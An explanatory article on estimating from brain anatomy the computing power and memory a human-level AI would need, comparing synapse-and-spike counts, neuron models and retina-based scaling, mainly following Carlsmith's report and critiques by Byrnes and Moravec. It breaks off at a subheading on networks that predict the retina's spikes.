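# How much computing power and memory a human-level AI system needs, estimated from the human brain

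## What is being compared when a computer is said to match the brain?

Brain-based estimates of computing power use the anatomy of the human brain to estimate how many operations per second and how many bytes of memory a computer would need to do the same cognitive work. The brain does this work with a roughly known number of cells and connections, operating at roughly known speeds, so a count of its parts should give some idea of how big the machine would have to be. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the comparison well known by forecasting when available computer hardware would equal the brain. Carlsmith (2020) later made one of the most detailed attempts at such an estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy that drew on consultations with more than 30 experts.

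A brain has no clock speed and no memory chips, so both sides of the comparison need some vocabulary first.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

The brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals, and roughly as many cells of other kinds. A typical neuron has a main body, branches (dendrites) that mostly receive signals, and one long fibre (the axon) that carries signals away. The axon splits at its end, and each place where a tip meets another neuron is a synapse. A human brain has somewhere between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, or thousands per neuron.

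Signals travel in two stages, one electrical and one chemical. A neuron keeps a voltage across its outer membrane, and incoming signals push that voltage up or down. If it reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, runs down the axon. When the spike arrives at a synapse, it can trigger the release of neurotransmitter molecules, which cross a gap of about 20 nanometres and open or close channels in the receiving neuron, shifting that neuron's voltage. The arrival of one spike at one synapse is called a synaptic event, and most estimates of the brain's speed count these events.

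Synapses differ in how strongly a spike affects the receiving neuron, and in whether it makes that neuron more or less likely to fire. Neuroscientists often summarise the expected effect in a single number, the synaptic weight. The weight changes with the past activity of both neurons, and these changes are among the main candidates for how the brain learns and stores what it has learned.

That textbook account is incomplete. Neurons also release slower chemical signals that spread to whole groups of cells, some neurons connect through direct electrical junctions, and some brain cells other than neurons may help process information.

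### Numbers, weights and chips

A computer stores every number as a string of bits. In a floating-point number, some bits hold the significant digits and others hold an exponent, much as in scientific notation. One addition or multiplication of two such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The usual measure of computing speed is the number of these operations per second, written FLOP/s.

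A number's precision is how many bits it gets. A 16-bit number takes two bytes and can have 65,536 different values. An 8-bit number takes one byte and has 256, and a 4-bit number takes half a byte and has 16. Some of the short formats hold whole numbers rather than floating-point ones, though people often quote their speeds alongside FLOP/s. Lower precision reduces the amount of data to store and move. It can also reduce accuracy, but Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, a review of the field, describe methods that compress a language model's stored numbers to three or four bits each with minimal loss.

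Those stored numbers are the model's weights, or parameters. The word "weight" was chosen by analogy with the synapse. An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a result that depends on the sum. A language model has billions of weights and produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its size in bytes is the number of weights times the bytes per weight, so a model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits (2 bytes) each takes up 16 gigabytes.

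Data centres do this work on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) identifies graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) as the popular ones. Both rely on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor.

Training a system, the process that sets its weights, takes far more arithmetic than running it afterwards. One image classifier that Carlsmith cites took about 10^19 FLOP to train and needs about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture. The brain-based estimates discussed here are for running a system, not training it.

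### Operations, capacity and bandwidth

An accelerator that runs a neural network needs enough arithmetic throughput, measured in FLOP/s. It also needs enough memory capacity, the number of bytes that fit in its attached fast memory, and enough memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that can move between that memory and the arithmetic units. A shortage of any one of these can limit performance, even when the other two are plentiful.

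For example, a language model with 10 billion one-byte weights could run on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022. The chip delivers nearly 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, according to *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for specialised language-model chips. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) reports that the H100's memory moves 3.35 terabytes per second.

The first requirement is memory capacity, which determines the minimum hardware that can hold a model, as Ma and Patterson point out. The weights take up 10 gigabytes, not counting the KV cache, the working memory that a language model keeps for each conversation. The model therefore does not fit on a device with 8 gigabytes, however fast the device computes. The owner can add a second device, reduce each weight to 4 bits, or keep some of the weights in slower memory elsewhere and accept the delay.

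Suppose the model fits in the chip's memory and a single user asks it to write something. For each token, the chip uses every weight in one multiplication and one addition, a total of 20 billion FLOP. This takes 20 microseconds at peak speed if the chip converts each weight to 16 bits as it computes. But the chip also has to fetch all 10 gigabytes of weights from memory, which takes 3 milliseconds at 3.35 terabytes per second, about 150 times as long. The model therefore writes at most about 335 tokens per second, however fast the chip can do arithmetic. The chip's utilisation, the share of its peak FLOP/s that it achieves, is under 1%.

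When the same model reads a 10,000-token document, the main limit becomes arithmetic instead of memory bandwidth. The chip can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel, so in principle it can fetch the weights once for the whole document, which still takes 3 milliseconds. The arithmetic grows to 200 trillion FLOP and takes at least a fifth of a second, so doubling the chip's bandwidth would save almost no time.

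Engineers put this in one line, the roofline model, which Patel and Singh use to compare accelerators:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of P and B × I

P is the chip's peak FLOP/s, B is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and I is the arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOPs the work performs per byte fetched. In the example above, writing text for one user has an intensity of 2, but the H100 needs about 300 (P divided by B) before its arithmetic units are fully used.

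*MLSYSIM* (2026), which describes software for modelling such systems, gives results for a model much like the one in the example, with 8 billion weights and generating text for one user on one GPU. Raising bandwidth by 10% cuts the delay per token by 8.8%, while raising peak FLOP/s by 10% has no effect. These results are calculated from the same roofline, not measured, so they confirm the arithmetic more than the rule itself. Still, the rule explains why people who build the hardware put so little trust in peak FLOP/s. Ma and Patterson warn that high FLOP/s on a giant chip does not necessarily mean high performance when a language model is generating text. A survey, *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), also calls peak FLOPs an insufficient measure and adds that traffic between chips can limit performance too.

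A synapse stores its weight and applies it in the same place, whereas an ordinary computer has to move numbers between the part that stores them and the part that does arithmetic. Adam Marblestone, an expert whom Carlsmith interviewed, said this difference could cause large overheads for a computer doing the brain's work.

### Enough, least and equivalent

People who ask how many FLOP/s would match the brain may be asking any of several questions, and the answers can differ by orders of magnitude.

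Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task a human brain can do, given the right software. He defines a task as a relation between inputs and outputs. One of his examples is to read a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, return code that solves it. Another is to review a paper submitted to *Nature* about as well as an average reviewer, and to finish within a week. The time limits matter because FLOP/s is a rate, and a slower machine can do the same work if it has longer. The definition doesn't require the machine to be conscious or to resemble the brain in its inner workings. The machine has to match one generic human brain, rather than the best human at every task simultaneously.

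He explains what such an estimate can and cannot show with an analogy. Someone wants to build a brick bridge across a river, wonders whether she has enough bricks, and knows of only one bridge like it. If the old bridge is brick, she can count its bricks. If there are 100,000, she knows that 100,000 are enough, but not how few a cleverer design would need, because she has studied one bridge and not the limits of bridge-building. If the old bridge is steel, she must first work out how many bricks do the same job as a given amount of steel.

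Nobody can count FLOPs in a brain, so each estimate has to assume how many FLOPs some biological event is equivalent to, and much of the disagreement is about that number. A model is called brain-scale if it has about as many weights as the brain has synapses. A human-level system, one that does cognitive work as well as a person, does not have to be brain-scale.

Carlsmith does not try to estimate the minimum FLOP/s needed to do the brain's tasks, which depends on the theoretical limits of algorithms. His estimates can only provide an upper bound, since if a given number of FLOP/s is enough, the minimum is no higher. Paul Christiano, an adviser to the project, expected that there are at least some tasks the brain performs close to as efficiently as possible, using most of its resources. If so, an estimate of the computation the brain does would be close to the minimum for those tasks, and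 a machine that had to do everything the brain does could not use much less. Carlsmith reports this idea but did not investigate it.

For other tasks the gap is enormous. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) rated the brain at 100 million MIPS (a MIPS is a million computer instructions per second) but put a person's ability at general-purpose calculation below a millionth of a MIPS, which is less than one instruction per second. A pocket calculator can do long division with a tiny fraction of the computing power estimated for the brain.

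"Equivalent" is the most common of the three terms and the hardest to define, because its meaning depends on what the computing power is for. If it means the FLOP/s needed to do the same tasks by any method, it is the same as the least FLOP/s that would suffice. If it means the FLOP/s needed to simulate the brain, the answer depends on how detailed the simulation must be. Carlsmith illustrates this with a computer chip. An Nvidia V100, an older GPU, performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. Simulating it transistor by transistor would take vastly more, yet nobody would call the larger figure the chip's speed. An estimate based on simulating the brain's molecules risks the same overcount, and there is no agreed level of detail to use instead.

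A more practical reading is the FLOP/s used by the first systems that people build to do the brain's tasks. These systems could well need more than the minimum, since early designs are seldom the most efficient. Carlsmith finds this reading more useful for forecasting, but the answer depends on the course of AI research as well as on the brain.

Older forecasts do not always keep these meanings apart. Moravec published a chart that rates animals and machines by the minimum computing power and memory a general-purpose computer would need to mimic their behaviour. But he estimated the brain's figure by scaling up computer vision programs that do some of the work of the retina, and a working program can show only that a certain amount of computing is enough, not that less would fail. The chart does plot both speed and memory, while many later comparisons cover only speed.

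### What a FLOP/s figure takes for granted

Carlsmith estimates only speed, measured in FLOP/s. To isolate it, he assumes that the computer has enough memory, bandwidth and other resources to use every FLOP/s without significant overheads. He also rules out absurdly large amounts of these resources, because a computer with unlimited memory could look up answers in a giant table and do hardly any arithmetic. He acknowledges that if a machine cannot store the information it needs, or cannot move it fast enough, its arithmetic units will be "some combination of useless and inefficiently idle".

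His central estimate, about 10^15 FLOP/s, is close to the peak speed of a single H100, but it doesn't follow that one such chip could do a person's thinking. Carlsmith says explicitly that his numbers don't support conclusions of this kind, even if they are credible. The system might not fit in the chip's memory. If it did fit, the chip might still run it at under 1% of peak speed, as the H100 runs the small model above. The right software would also have to exist, and he thinks it may be very hard to create.

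Memory has already limited brain simulations. Eugene Izhikevich, who built a large one, could not store all the synaptic weights, which would have taken some 10,000 terabytes. His program instead regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step, which required more computation but less memory.

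## How many operations per second does counting synapses and spikes give?

The most common way to estimate the brain's computing speed multiplies three numbers: how many synapses the brain has, how many spikes reach an average synapse each second, and how many FLOPs a computer needs to reproduce the effect of one spike. Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method. His figures give a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s:

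- Low: 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s
- High: 10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOPs = 10^17 FLOP/s

A middle case of 3 × 10^14 synapses, 0.3 spikes per second and 10 FLOPs comes to about 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate.

The top of the range is 10,000 times the bottom. The synapse count accounts for a factor of ten, the firing rate for another ten, and the FLOPs per synaptic event for a hundred, as much as the other two combined. Neuroscientists can measure synapse counts and firing rates, though only roughly, but the number of FLOPs per event is a judgement about how much biological detail matters.

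The method works only if a computer can leave out most of what goes on inside a cell. Carlsmith argues that it can, because a process inside a neuron can affect what a person does only by changing the signals that the neuron sends to other cells. So a model that produces the right signals can leave out the rest.

Many earlier writers did the same multiplication and got answers from about 10^12 to 10^17, in various units of computation. Carlsmith found that they used nearly the same method and differed mainly in their synapse counts and firing rates. Their rough agreement is therefore weak evidence, because an error in the method would affect all their estimates.

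### How many synapses, and how many spikes?

Synapses are hard to count because they are only 200 to 500 nanometres across, too small to see without an electron microscope, and they start to decay soon after death. Synapse counts for the whole brain are therefore extrapolations. The usual range of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses comes from multiplying roughly 100 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each.

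The upper figure looks too high. It requires nearly every neuron to have 10,000 synapses, but about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement, and most of those are small cells with relatively few synapses. If the other 17 billion neurons have 10,000 synapses each, they have 1.7 × 10^14 in total. Carlsmith cites a similar estimate from the research group AI Impacts, 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) makes a similar objection. It traces the 10^15 figure to an unexplained number in a talk by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, and to a calculation that rounded several numbers up and treated every neuron as if it were a large cortical one.

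Wrong assumptions about firing rates have caused bigger errors. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times per second, and several older estimates assumed that synapses constantly receive spikes at about that rate. Recordings from living animals mostly show rates between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second. Even these recordings may overstate the average, because traditional methods tend to pick out the most active cells. By one estimate, over 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly fire.

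The brain's energy supply sets a firmer limit. In 2003, the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated how much energy a spike uses and how many spikes the cortex's energy supply can support. He estimated an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or 0.94 if every assumption was chosen to minimize the energy per spike. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would use more than the whole body does. Carlsmith gives these figures the most weight and uses a range of 0.1 to 1. Experts he interviewed tended to use 1 to 10. If the true rate were 10, the top of Carlsmith's compute range would rise to 10^18 operations per second, but Lennie's estimate would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more.

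The energy limit also makes it less likely that the synapse count and the firing rate are both at their maximum. If a spike takes more energy when it has more synapses to drive, a brain with 10^15 synapses can fire fewer spikes on the same energy than a brain with 10^14. Carlsmith raises this possibility but doesn't pursue it. He estimates 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second, and the high end is probably too high because it multiplies the largest synapse count by the largest firing rate.

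### What does one synaptic event cost?

The simplest estimate is one FLOP each time a spike reaches a synapse, because the computer adds the synapse's weight to the voltage of the receiving neuron. An artificial neural network also multiplies each weight by an input, which makes two FLOPs, but a spike either happens or doesn't, so no multiplication is needed. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough.

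Many real synapses are unreliable. The chance that a spike releases any neurotransmitter is under 10% at some synapses and over 90% at others. Paul Christiano thought a program could imitate this with little computation by drawing random numbers from a simple distribution. Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith interviewed, considered it an open question whether the brain manipulates the randomness in more complicated ways.

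After a spike arrives, channels in the receiving neuron open and then close over about 20 milliseconds, so spikes that arrive close together can add up in a way that widely spaced ones do not. In 2010 the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOPs per event to model this time course. Two of Carlsmith's experts thought a model could easily summarise it or leave it out. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOPs covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and adds a margin, not based on measurement, for any other processes that might be involved.

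A more important assumption is that the computer computes nothing for a synapse until a spike arrives. Some simulations update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, this takes 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, at least a thousand times the number of synaptic events, and each update may take several FLOPs. A large cortical simulation in 2009 avoided this extra work by updating its neurons at every step but its synapses only when a spike arrived. But if synapses do something important between spikes, the estimate rises by a few orders of magnitude.

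### Adding the decision to fire

A simulation also has to compute whether each neuron fires, which may take roughly as many operations as processing the spikes that arrive at its synapses. The brain has at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons, but the simulation may have to check a thousand times per second whether each neuron fires, while the average synapse receives at most one spike per second.

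The cost then depends on the neuron model. Carlsmith scales several of them up to 10^11 neurons:

| Model of one neuron | FLOPs per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit, as in artificial networks | 1 | 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's spiking neuron (two short equations) | 13 | 1 ms | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley (the cell's ion channels, ignoring its shape) | 120 | 0.1 ms | 10^17 |
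| Deep network fitted to a simulated cortical neuron | 10^7 | 1 ms | 10^21 |
| Detailed simulation of that neuron, branch by branch | perhaps 10^10 | 1 ms | perhaps 10^24 |

He takes the first three rows as his range, which again runs from 10^13 to 10^17. He suspects that the Hodgkin–Huxley model is already more than the brain's tasks require.

His main evidence is that simple models predict spikes fairly well, though the tests have been easy. One simplified model predicted 96% of spikes to within two milliseconds, but the spikes came from a more detailed model rather than a living cell. With real cortical neurons in a dish, simplified models predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes. Those experimenters injected current straight into the cell body, which skips any processing in the dendrites. It's also unclear how accurate the predictions need to be. Carlsmith points out that someone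 could predict the volume and turn-taking of a conversation quite accurately without being able to produce a meaningful sentence.

The computation required falls sharply if the computer doesn't have to check every neuron at every step. Christiano suggested that a program could collect a neuron's inputs for a while and then work out all its spikes for that period at once. Sarpeshkar counted computation for the Hodgkin–Huxley model only when a neuron fires, using the 1,200 FLOPs needed to run the model for one millisecond. At one spike per second, this reduces the model's whole-brain estimate from 10^17 to about 10^14 FLOP/s.

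### Adding learning

People learn while they work, so a machine that can do every task a brain can must also learn. Carlsmith calls learning one of the largest uncertainties in the method, because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns.

The known candidates for how synapses learn mostly need little computation. A Hebbian rule, which strengthens or weakens a synapse depending on the activity of the neurons on both sides of it, might take 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, takes about twice as much computation as running a network with fixed weights. A model by Benna and Fusi gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories don't wipe out old ones. Carlsmith estimates that it would multiply the computation needed by between 2 and 30, but he is very uncertain.

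Some of the changes involved in learning are also rare. In one study of adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses form, appeared or disappeared over two weeks. A computer could use a huge number of FLOPs to simulate each such change without raising the total much. Energy use also suggests that learning adds a modest amount of computation. Lennie estimated that ordinary signalling takes more than half of the cortex's energy, so if computation is proportional to energy use, including learning would less than double the FLOPs needed for signalling alone. That assumption is doubtful, because a process that uses very little energy in a cell can still take many FLOPs to simulate.

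Carlsmith allows from under 1 to 100 FLOPs per synaptic event for learning, which keeps the estimate within the same range as before. The estimate could be much higher if the brain learned by adjusting something more numerous than synapses, such as ion channels, which the neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested.

The budgets for synapses, firing and learning add up to between 3 × 10^13 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but Carlsmith thinks that taking this sum literally would be misleadingly precise. He says he started from one FLOP per synaptic event, noticed that a margin of 10 to 100 times would cover many of the other models, and chose the budgets' limits with that in mind. Because he did not work out the three budgets independently, their matching ranges are not evidence that any of them is right.

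### Do dendrites need much more?

The strongest biological reason to expect a higher number is that dendrites process signals as well as carry them. Inputs on the same branch can amplify or block one another, and a branch can produce electrical spikes of its own. A model that adds up all the inputs and compares the total with a threshold leaves out these effects.

According to the review *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel showed in 2003 that predicting the output of a cortical pyramidal neuron takes an artificial network with at least two layers, with a hidden layer representing the dendritic branches and an output layer representing the cell body. Some dendrites can compute an "exclusive or", responding to either of two inputs but not to both together, which a single threshold unit cannot do. Human neurons may do more computation in their dendrites than those of other animals. In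 simulations described in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a human neuron from the upper layers of the cortex could sustain about 25 independent dendritic spikes at once, compared with 14 for a rat neuron.

These abilities need not add much computation. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that because dendrites form a branching tree, a neuron can't have more branch points than inputs, and so can't perform more non-linear steps (operations other than plain addition) than it has inputs. Suppose an addition takes 1 FLOP and a non-linear step takes 10. A neuron that adds 1,000 inputs and applies one non-linear step uses 1,010 FLOPs. If 10 branches each handle 100 inputs and pass their results to the cell body, the total is 1,120. With as many branches as inputs, the total is only about 11 times the original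 1,010.

This example counts operations for all 1,000 inputs at every step, while the basic estimate counts them only when a spike arrives. At one spike per second per synapse, a neuron with 1,000 synapses receives about one spike per millisecond, so updating 100 branches every millisecond could multiply the number of operations by hundreds. Each extra branch adds 11 FLOPs in Amodei's example, so 25 branches updated a thousand times per second would add 275,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. That is still within Carlsmith's range, and most neurons are much smaller than the ones with 25 independent branches. Kurzweil allowed more in 2005, assuming a thousand calculations per synaptic event for dendrites, which took his upper estimate to 10^19 calculations per second.

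#### The deep network that imitates one neuron

A 2021 study by Beniaguev and colleagues seemed to imply a much higher figure still. They fed random spikes through 1,278 input channels into a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of the cortex, and recorded its voltage and the spikes it produced. Then they trained artificial networks to predict that output from the same input, millisecond by millisecond. The network that succeeded was a temporal convolutional network, which applies learned filters to a sliding window of recent input. It had seven layers of 128 channels each and about 10 million parameters.

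The researchers repeated the exercise after removing the current through NMDA receptors, whose effect depends on the local voltage and lasts unusually long. A network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was then enough to imitate the neuron. Most of the difficulty therefore came from this one known mechanism in the dendrites.

Carlsmith used the preprint to calculate how much computation the network needs. The first layer performs 1,278 × 35 × 128 multiply-and-add steps per millisecond, or 5.7 million, and the other six layers together perform 3.4 million. At two FLOPs per step, the total is roughly 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons, which is 20,000 times the top of his range. He called the result suggestive but did not rely on it, partly because a smaller network might perform as well.

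In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) trained a different, much smaller model on the same data. With about 53,000 parameters, it reached the accuracy that Beniaguev and colleagues had counted as good enough. The model has a set of memory units that each fade at their own rate, much as voltages and chemical concentrations do in a cell, and a small network that updates them from the incoming spikes. It needed about 20 of these units. A second version, which first adds up the inputs from neighbouring synapses, as a dendritic branch might, needed only about 8,000 parameters. Even a standard recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, reached that accuracy with 266,000.

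If every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, as is roughly true of the original network, the 8,000-parameter version needs 1.6 × 10^7 FLOP/s per neuron. For 10^11 neurons that is about 10^18 FLOP/s, more than a thousand times less than the original figure. Both networks imitate the same neuron, so most of the 10^21 came from using an unsuitable kind of network.

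The remaining figure is still above Carlsmith's range, but it treats every neuron as a large cortical cell. Leaving out the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons reduces it to about 3 × 10^17. The model also processes all its inputs every millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived. On the other hand, all of these networks imitate a simulated neuron, and a faithful copy of a living one could need more computation if living neurons do things the simulation leaves out. Spieler and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped significantly when they simplified how their model combines inputs, so modeling dendrites does seem to require more than plain addition.

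The size of such a network also doesn't measure what a neuron can do. Carlsmith notes that a hurricane can't do what a supercomputer does, even though it may take a supercomputer to predict the hurricane. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this directly by trying to teach a living neuron a task that their network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that one neuron could do it.

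### Glia, chemical signals and finer simulations

Some of the brain's other signals clearly matter, but Carlsmith doubts they add much to the total, because most are slower, less precise or less common than spikes.

Neuropeptides are slow chemical signals that spread to whole groups of cells. They can change how circuits behave, but a neuron may need several hundred spikes to release one packet of them. A computer could represent such a signal with a few slowly changing numbers.

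Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are harder to dismiss. In zebrafish, glia called astrocytes track whether the fish's actions are failing and help it change its behaviour. A human astrocyte may contact about two million synapses. But the brain has about as many glia as neurons, though textbooks long claimed ten times as many, and astrocytes make up 20% to 40% of glia. By one estimate, a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron. If each glial cell took as much computation to model as a neuron, the total would roughly double, which is a small change in an estimate that already spans a factor of 10,000.

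Carlsmith is less sure about direct electrical connections between neurons. These connections pass signals continuously, so a model might have to update them a thousand times per second. They could then require as much computation as ordinary synapses even if they were a thousand times less numerous. He leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists treat them as minor, though he accepts that neuroscientists may focus partly on what their instruments can measure.

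People who want to copy a whole brain into a computer start from much higher numbers. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the cost at different levels of detail in 2008, and AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* gives their figures for the three levels that participants at a workshop on brain emulation found most plausible:

- 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons
- 10^22 FLOP/s for the cells' electrophysiology, meaning the currents and ion channels in their membranes
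- 10^25 FLOP/s for the metabolome, which adds the concentrations of the small molecules inside the cells

The 10^18 figure is closer to Carlsmith's range than it looks. Sandberg and Bostrom generally count operations for every component at every time step, and Carlsmith's count rises to between 10^17 and 10^18 if he does that for synapses. He also suspects their figure contains an error, since 10^15 components at 10 FLOPs each, a thousand times per second, would make 10^19. The two higher figures are for a different purpose. An emulation is supposed to work even if nobody understands how the brain computes, so its builders have to include any detail that might matter. The participants had also chosen to attend a workshop on brain emulation, so they were not a neutral sample.

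Detailed simulation can also be very wasteful. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* describes a trained network that reproduces most of the voltage changes of detailed layer 5 neuron models and closely matches their spike times. For a group of 50 cells, it ran more than a thousand times faster than the usual simulation software. This compares running times, not FLOPs, but it suggests that detailed simulations need so much computing power largely because of how they do the calculation.

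### The case for 10^14 or less

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks Carlsmith was too cautious at every step and calls 10^14 FLOP/s "a very conservative upper bound" for human-level AI. He prefers 10^14 synapses and about 0.1 spikes per second, and rounds the product up to 10^13 to 10^14 synaptic events per second. He allows one FLOP for each event. He considers it plausible that dendrites do "basically just some ANDs and ORs", which would take far less computation than a FLOP. Some dendrites can also compute an exclusive "or", but this does not weaken his argument because a computer can do that operation just as easily.

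That gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. He then divides by about another 100, because programmers who understood the brain's algorithms could run them directly instead of simulating the neurons that run them. He acknowledges that he offers no justification for the number.

His limit of 10^14 FLOP/s holds without the extra factor of 100 if each event takes one FLOP and nothing else requires much computation. But his calculation doesn't separately include the work of determining when a neuron fires. Izhikevich's fairly simple neuron model, updated every millisecond, takes 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain, ten times his limit. To stay under 10^14, he needs a cruder neuron model, less frequent updates, or part of that unsupported factor of 100. If each event takes 100 FLOPs, he needs most or all of the factor.

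He defends the factor with analogies. A laptop's processor can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles. The laptop can also simulate a pocket calculator's chip, tracking thousands of transistors and wires as the chip does the multiplication. This gives the same answer but is slower by orders of magnitude.

In December 2025 he added an example about the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. According to a 2011 article, a programmer who wanted to imitate the console perfectly struggled to get his program to run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC. Programs that played the games well enough had run on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. The two PCs' clock speeds differ by a factor of 120, close to Byrnes's 100, but the gap in computing power is larger because newer processors do more in each cycle. Simulating individual transistors takes even more computing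 power. According to the same article, the fastest computers of 2011 could not simulate the circuits of *Pong*, a game from 1972, in real time.

Carlsmith's example of this overcount uses the V100, a GPU. Counting one FLOP per transistor per clock tick would give 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, 200,000 times the chip's real speed. He also mentions a transistor-level simulation of the 6502, a 1-megahertz processor. The simulation ran at 1 kilohertz on a computer with a clock of about 1 gigahertz, so each simulated clock cycle took about a million cycles of the host computer.

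The examples show that counting the wrong components can overestimate a machine's computing power by a factor of a hundred to a million, but not that synapses are the wrong components. Counting synaptic events already leaves out molecules and ion channels, which are arguably the closer match for transistors, so the examples are stronger evidence against the estimates of 10^22 and 10^25 than against 10^15. The result also depends on which machine is compared to the brain. For an artificial neural network instead of a calculator, counting one multiplication and one addition per connection gives almost exactly the right number of operations, so there is no factor of 100 to remove.

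The programmers who wrote the fast console emulators also knew what the games were supposed to do, and they often patched their programs for a particular game when something went wrong. Nobody knows the brain that well. In 2017, Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502 chip. They had access to every part of it and found interesting patterns, but could not work out how the chip processes information. There may be a way to do what the brain does with fewer operations than a detailed simulation needs, but it could be hard to find.

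Digital computers could also be less efficient than the brain. Sarpeshkar pointed out that an analogue circuit can add two numbers by joining their currents in one wire, while a digital chip needs a circuit of transistors to do the same. If neurons rely on physical shortcuts like this, a digital computer may need many operations to replace something that takes almost none of the brain's resources.

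Better evidence for a lower number is that the brain seems to use large groups of unreliable neurons to represent a single quantity. Recordings suggest that activity in local networks of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten independent dimensions. A digital computer does not have this noise, so it might be able to track the ten quantities instead of the individual neurons, which could make the required FLOP/s much smaller. Carlsmith did not work out how much smaller, but he wrote that he would have looked into this first if he had had more time.

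## Do other ways of estimating the brain's operations per second agree?

Counting synapses and spikes gives a wide range, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, mostly because nobody knows how much biological detail a computer has to reproduce. Carlsmith also considered three methods meant to avoid this problem. The functional method takes the computing power a machine needs to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. The limit method calculates the most computation the brain's energy supply could support. The communication method compares the traffic between neurons with the traffic inside a computer.

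### Scaling up from the retina

The best-known functional estimate is Moravec's, which starts from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand the retina unusually well, and robot vision programs do some of the same work. About a million output cells, called ganglion cells, send their fibres down the optic nerve. Each one covers its own patch of the image and signals differences in brightness across space (an edge) or over time (motion). Moravec calculated as follows:

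- A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or motion.
- A million detections therefore take 100 million instructions.
- The retina processes about ten images per second, so matching it takes 10^9 instructions per second.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10^14 instructions per second.

The estimate in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) is a tenth of Carlsmith's central estimate if one instruction counts as one FLOP. Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have that much computing power in the 2020s. He was not far off on raw speed, since a V100 GPU, which is about that fast, cost about $10,000 in 2020.

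The last step of the calculation, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is the shakiest. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that in the mid-1980s he scaled the same retina figure by number of neurons and got 10^13 operations per second for the whole brain. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and this raised his estimate tenfold. Sandberg objected that retina and brain tissue are too different to compare by volume, and preferred to count neurons.

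Carlsmith tried several other ways of scaling up from the retina to the brain. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina and uses about 4,000 times as much energy, but it has 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Estimates of the retina's weight also differ. Moravec used 0.02 grams, which makes the brain 75,000 times heavier, and he rounded this up to 100,000. Sarpeshkar's figure is 0.4 grams, which reduces the ratio to about 4,000. Depending on the factor used, Moravec's retina estimate implies from 10^12 to 10^15 operations per second for the brain.

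Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina can anticipate where a moving object will be, signal when an expected flash fails to appear, and adjust to enormous changes in light. Moravec's estimate of 10^9 leaves out the computation these functions require.

#### Networks that predict the retina's spikes

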